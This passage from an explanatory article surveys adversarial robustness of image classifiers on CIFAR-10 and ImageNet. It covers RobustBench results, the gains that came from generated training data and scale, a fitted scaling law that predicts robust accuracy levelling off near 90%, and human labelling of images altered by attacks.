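Each addition seemed to improve robustness by one to five points, but left its network no more robust than before. The remaining robustness comes from the underlying adversarial training. RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks to keep designers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack.

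The highest figure without a known problem of this kind is 74.97%, from Wu, Song and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Their network, which is 95.76% accurate on unaltered images, is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. It is an ordinary differentiable network, so its design gives no particular reason to suspect masking, but an adaptive attack could still lower the figure.

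Robustness is harder to achieve on ImageNet, even with ε at 4/255. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested a PGD-trained network that had 63.4% accuracy on unaltered photographs and measured its robust accuracy at 27.6%. Newer, larger designs now lead. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses two of them, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, both trained with only three PGD steps. In February 2025, these two, their smaller versions and three networks built on them held seven of the top 24 places on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard.

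### How much came from data and compute

Measured robustness on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since 2017, but the training attack has barely changed. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten steps of the same size with the TRADES loss, and Wu and colleagues also used ten-step TRADES.

The best RobustBench entry trained without outside or generated images scores 58.09%, 14 points above the Mądry network. Those 14 points come from better training procedures and a wider network. The other 16 or 17 points came with more data, along with larger networks and longer training.

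Results for one design, WideResNet-70-16, make the effect of data easier to see:

| Training images | Year | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 57.14% |
| With outside images | 2020 | 65.87% |
| With 1 million generated images | 2021 | 64.20% |
| With 100 million generated images | 2021 | 66.10% |
| With 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 70.69% |

The training procedures also changed between these papers, so not all of the 13.5-point rise is due to data. The two results from 2020 are the closest comparison because they come from the same paper, where outside images added 8.7 points.

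In a cleaner test, Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer for 1,000 epochs with different mixtures of real and generated images, then measured its robust accuracy with 40-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with only the CIFAR-10 training set and 73.77% with 90% generated images. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 77.16% to 94.40%. Generated images alone gave 73.56% robust accuracy, almost as high as the best mixture.

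This fits the original experiments, in which much of the wide network's robustness didn't carry over to new images. More varied training images should help it carry over. They also seem to reduce robust overfitting, since Wu and colleagues could use the final weights without stopping early.

Switching to a transformer added little by itself. The smaller transformer had 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 71.07% for the best earlier WideResNet variant. A larger transformer reached 72.17%, and training the smaller one three times as long raised its accuracy to 72.52%. The 74.97% result came from training the larger transformer for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000. But transformers needed a suitable optimiser. With the standard one, the smaller transformer reached only 75% accuracy on unaltered images.

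### Is there a ceiling near 90%?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far more data and compute could go. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the adversarial loss with a formula of the form

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. With good images, the best use of extra compute was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

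The formula implied that the 2023 record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the data it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same total compute to train a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Their network that reached 73.71% used more compute, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

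The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. That is close to a billion times the compute used for the study's best network, so the prediction extends far beyond the data. The 74.97% that Wu and colleagues reached is consistent with slow gains from scale but is little evidence of where the ceiling is.

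Part of the ceiling may come from the benchmark. AutoAttack fooled the 73.71% network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled those altered images with about 64% accuracy, roughly 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the originals. If people labelled all the other altered images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, most of the human participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. A picture of a horse could be altered within the usual limit of 8/255 until people no longer thought it showed a horse. A classifier that kept the original label for every image within that limit would therefore sometimes be wrong.

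Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the correction could only raise it, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes. The human score of 90.46% comes from only three people, all from one team, and the attack was aimed at the network rather than at them. Its close match to the predicted ceiling could be partly luck. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often, so human accuracy might fall as networks improve.
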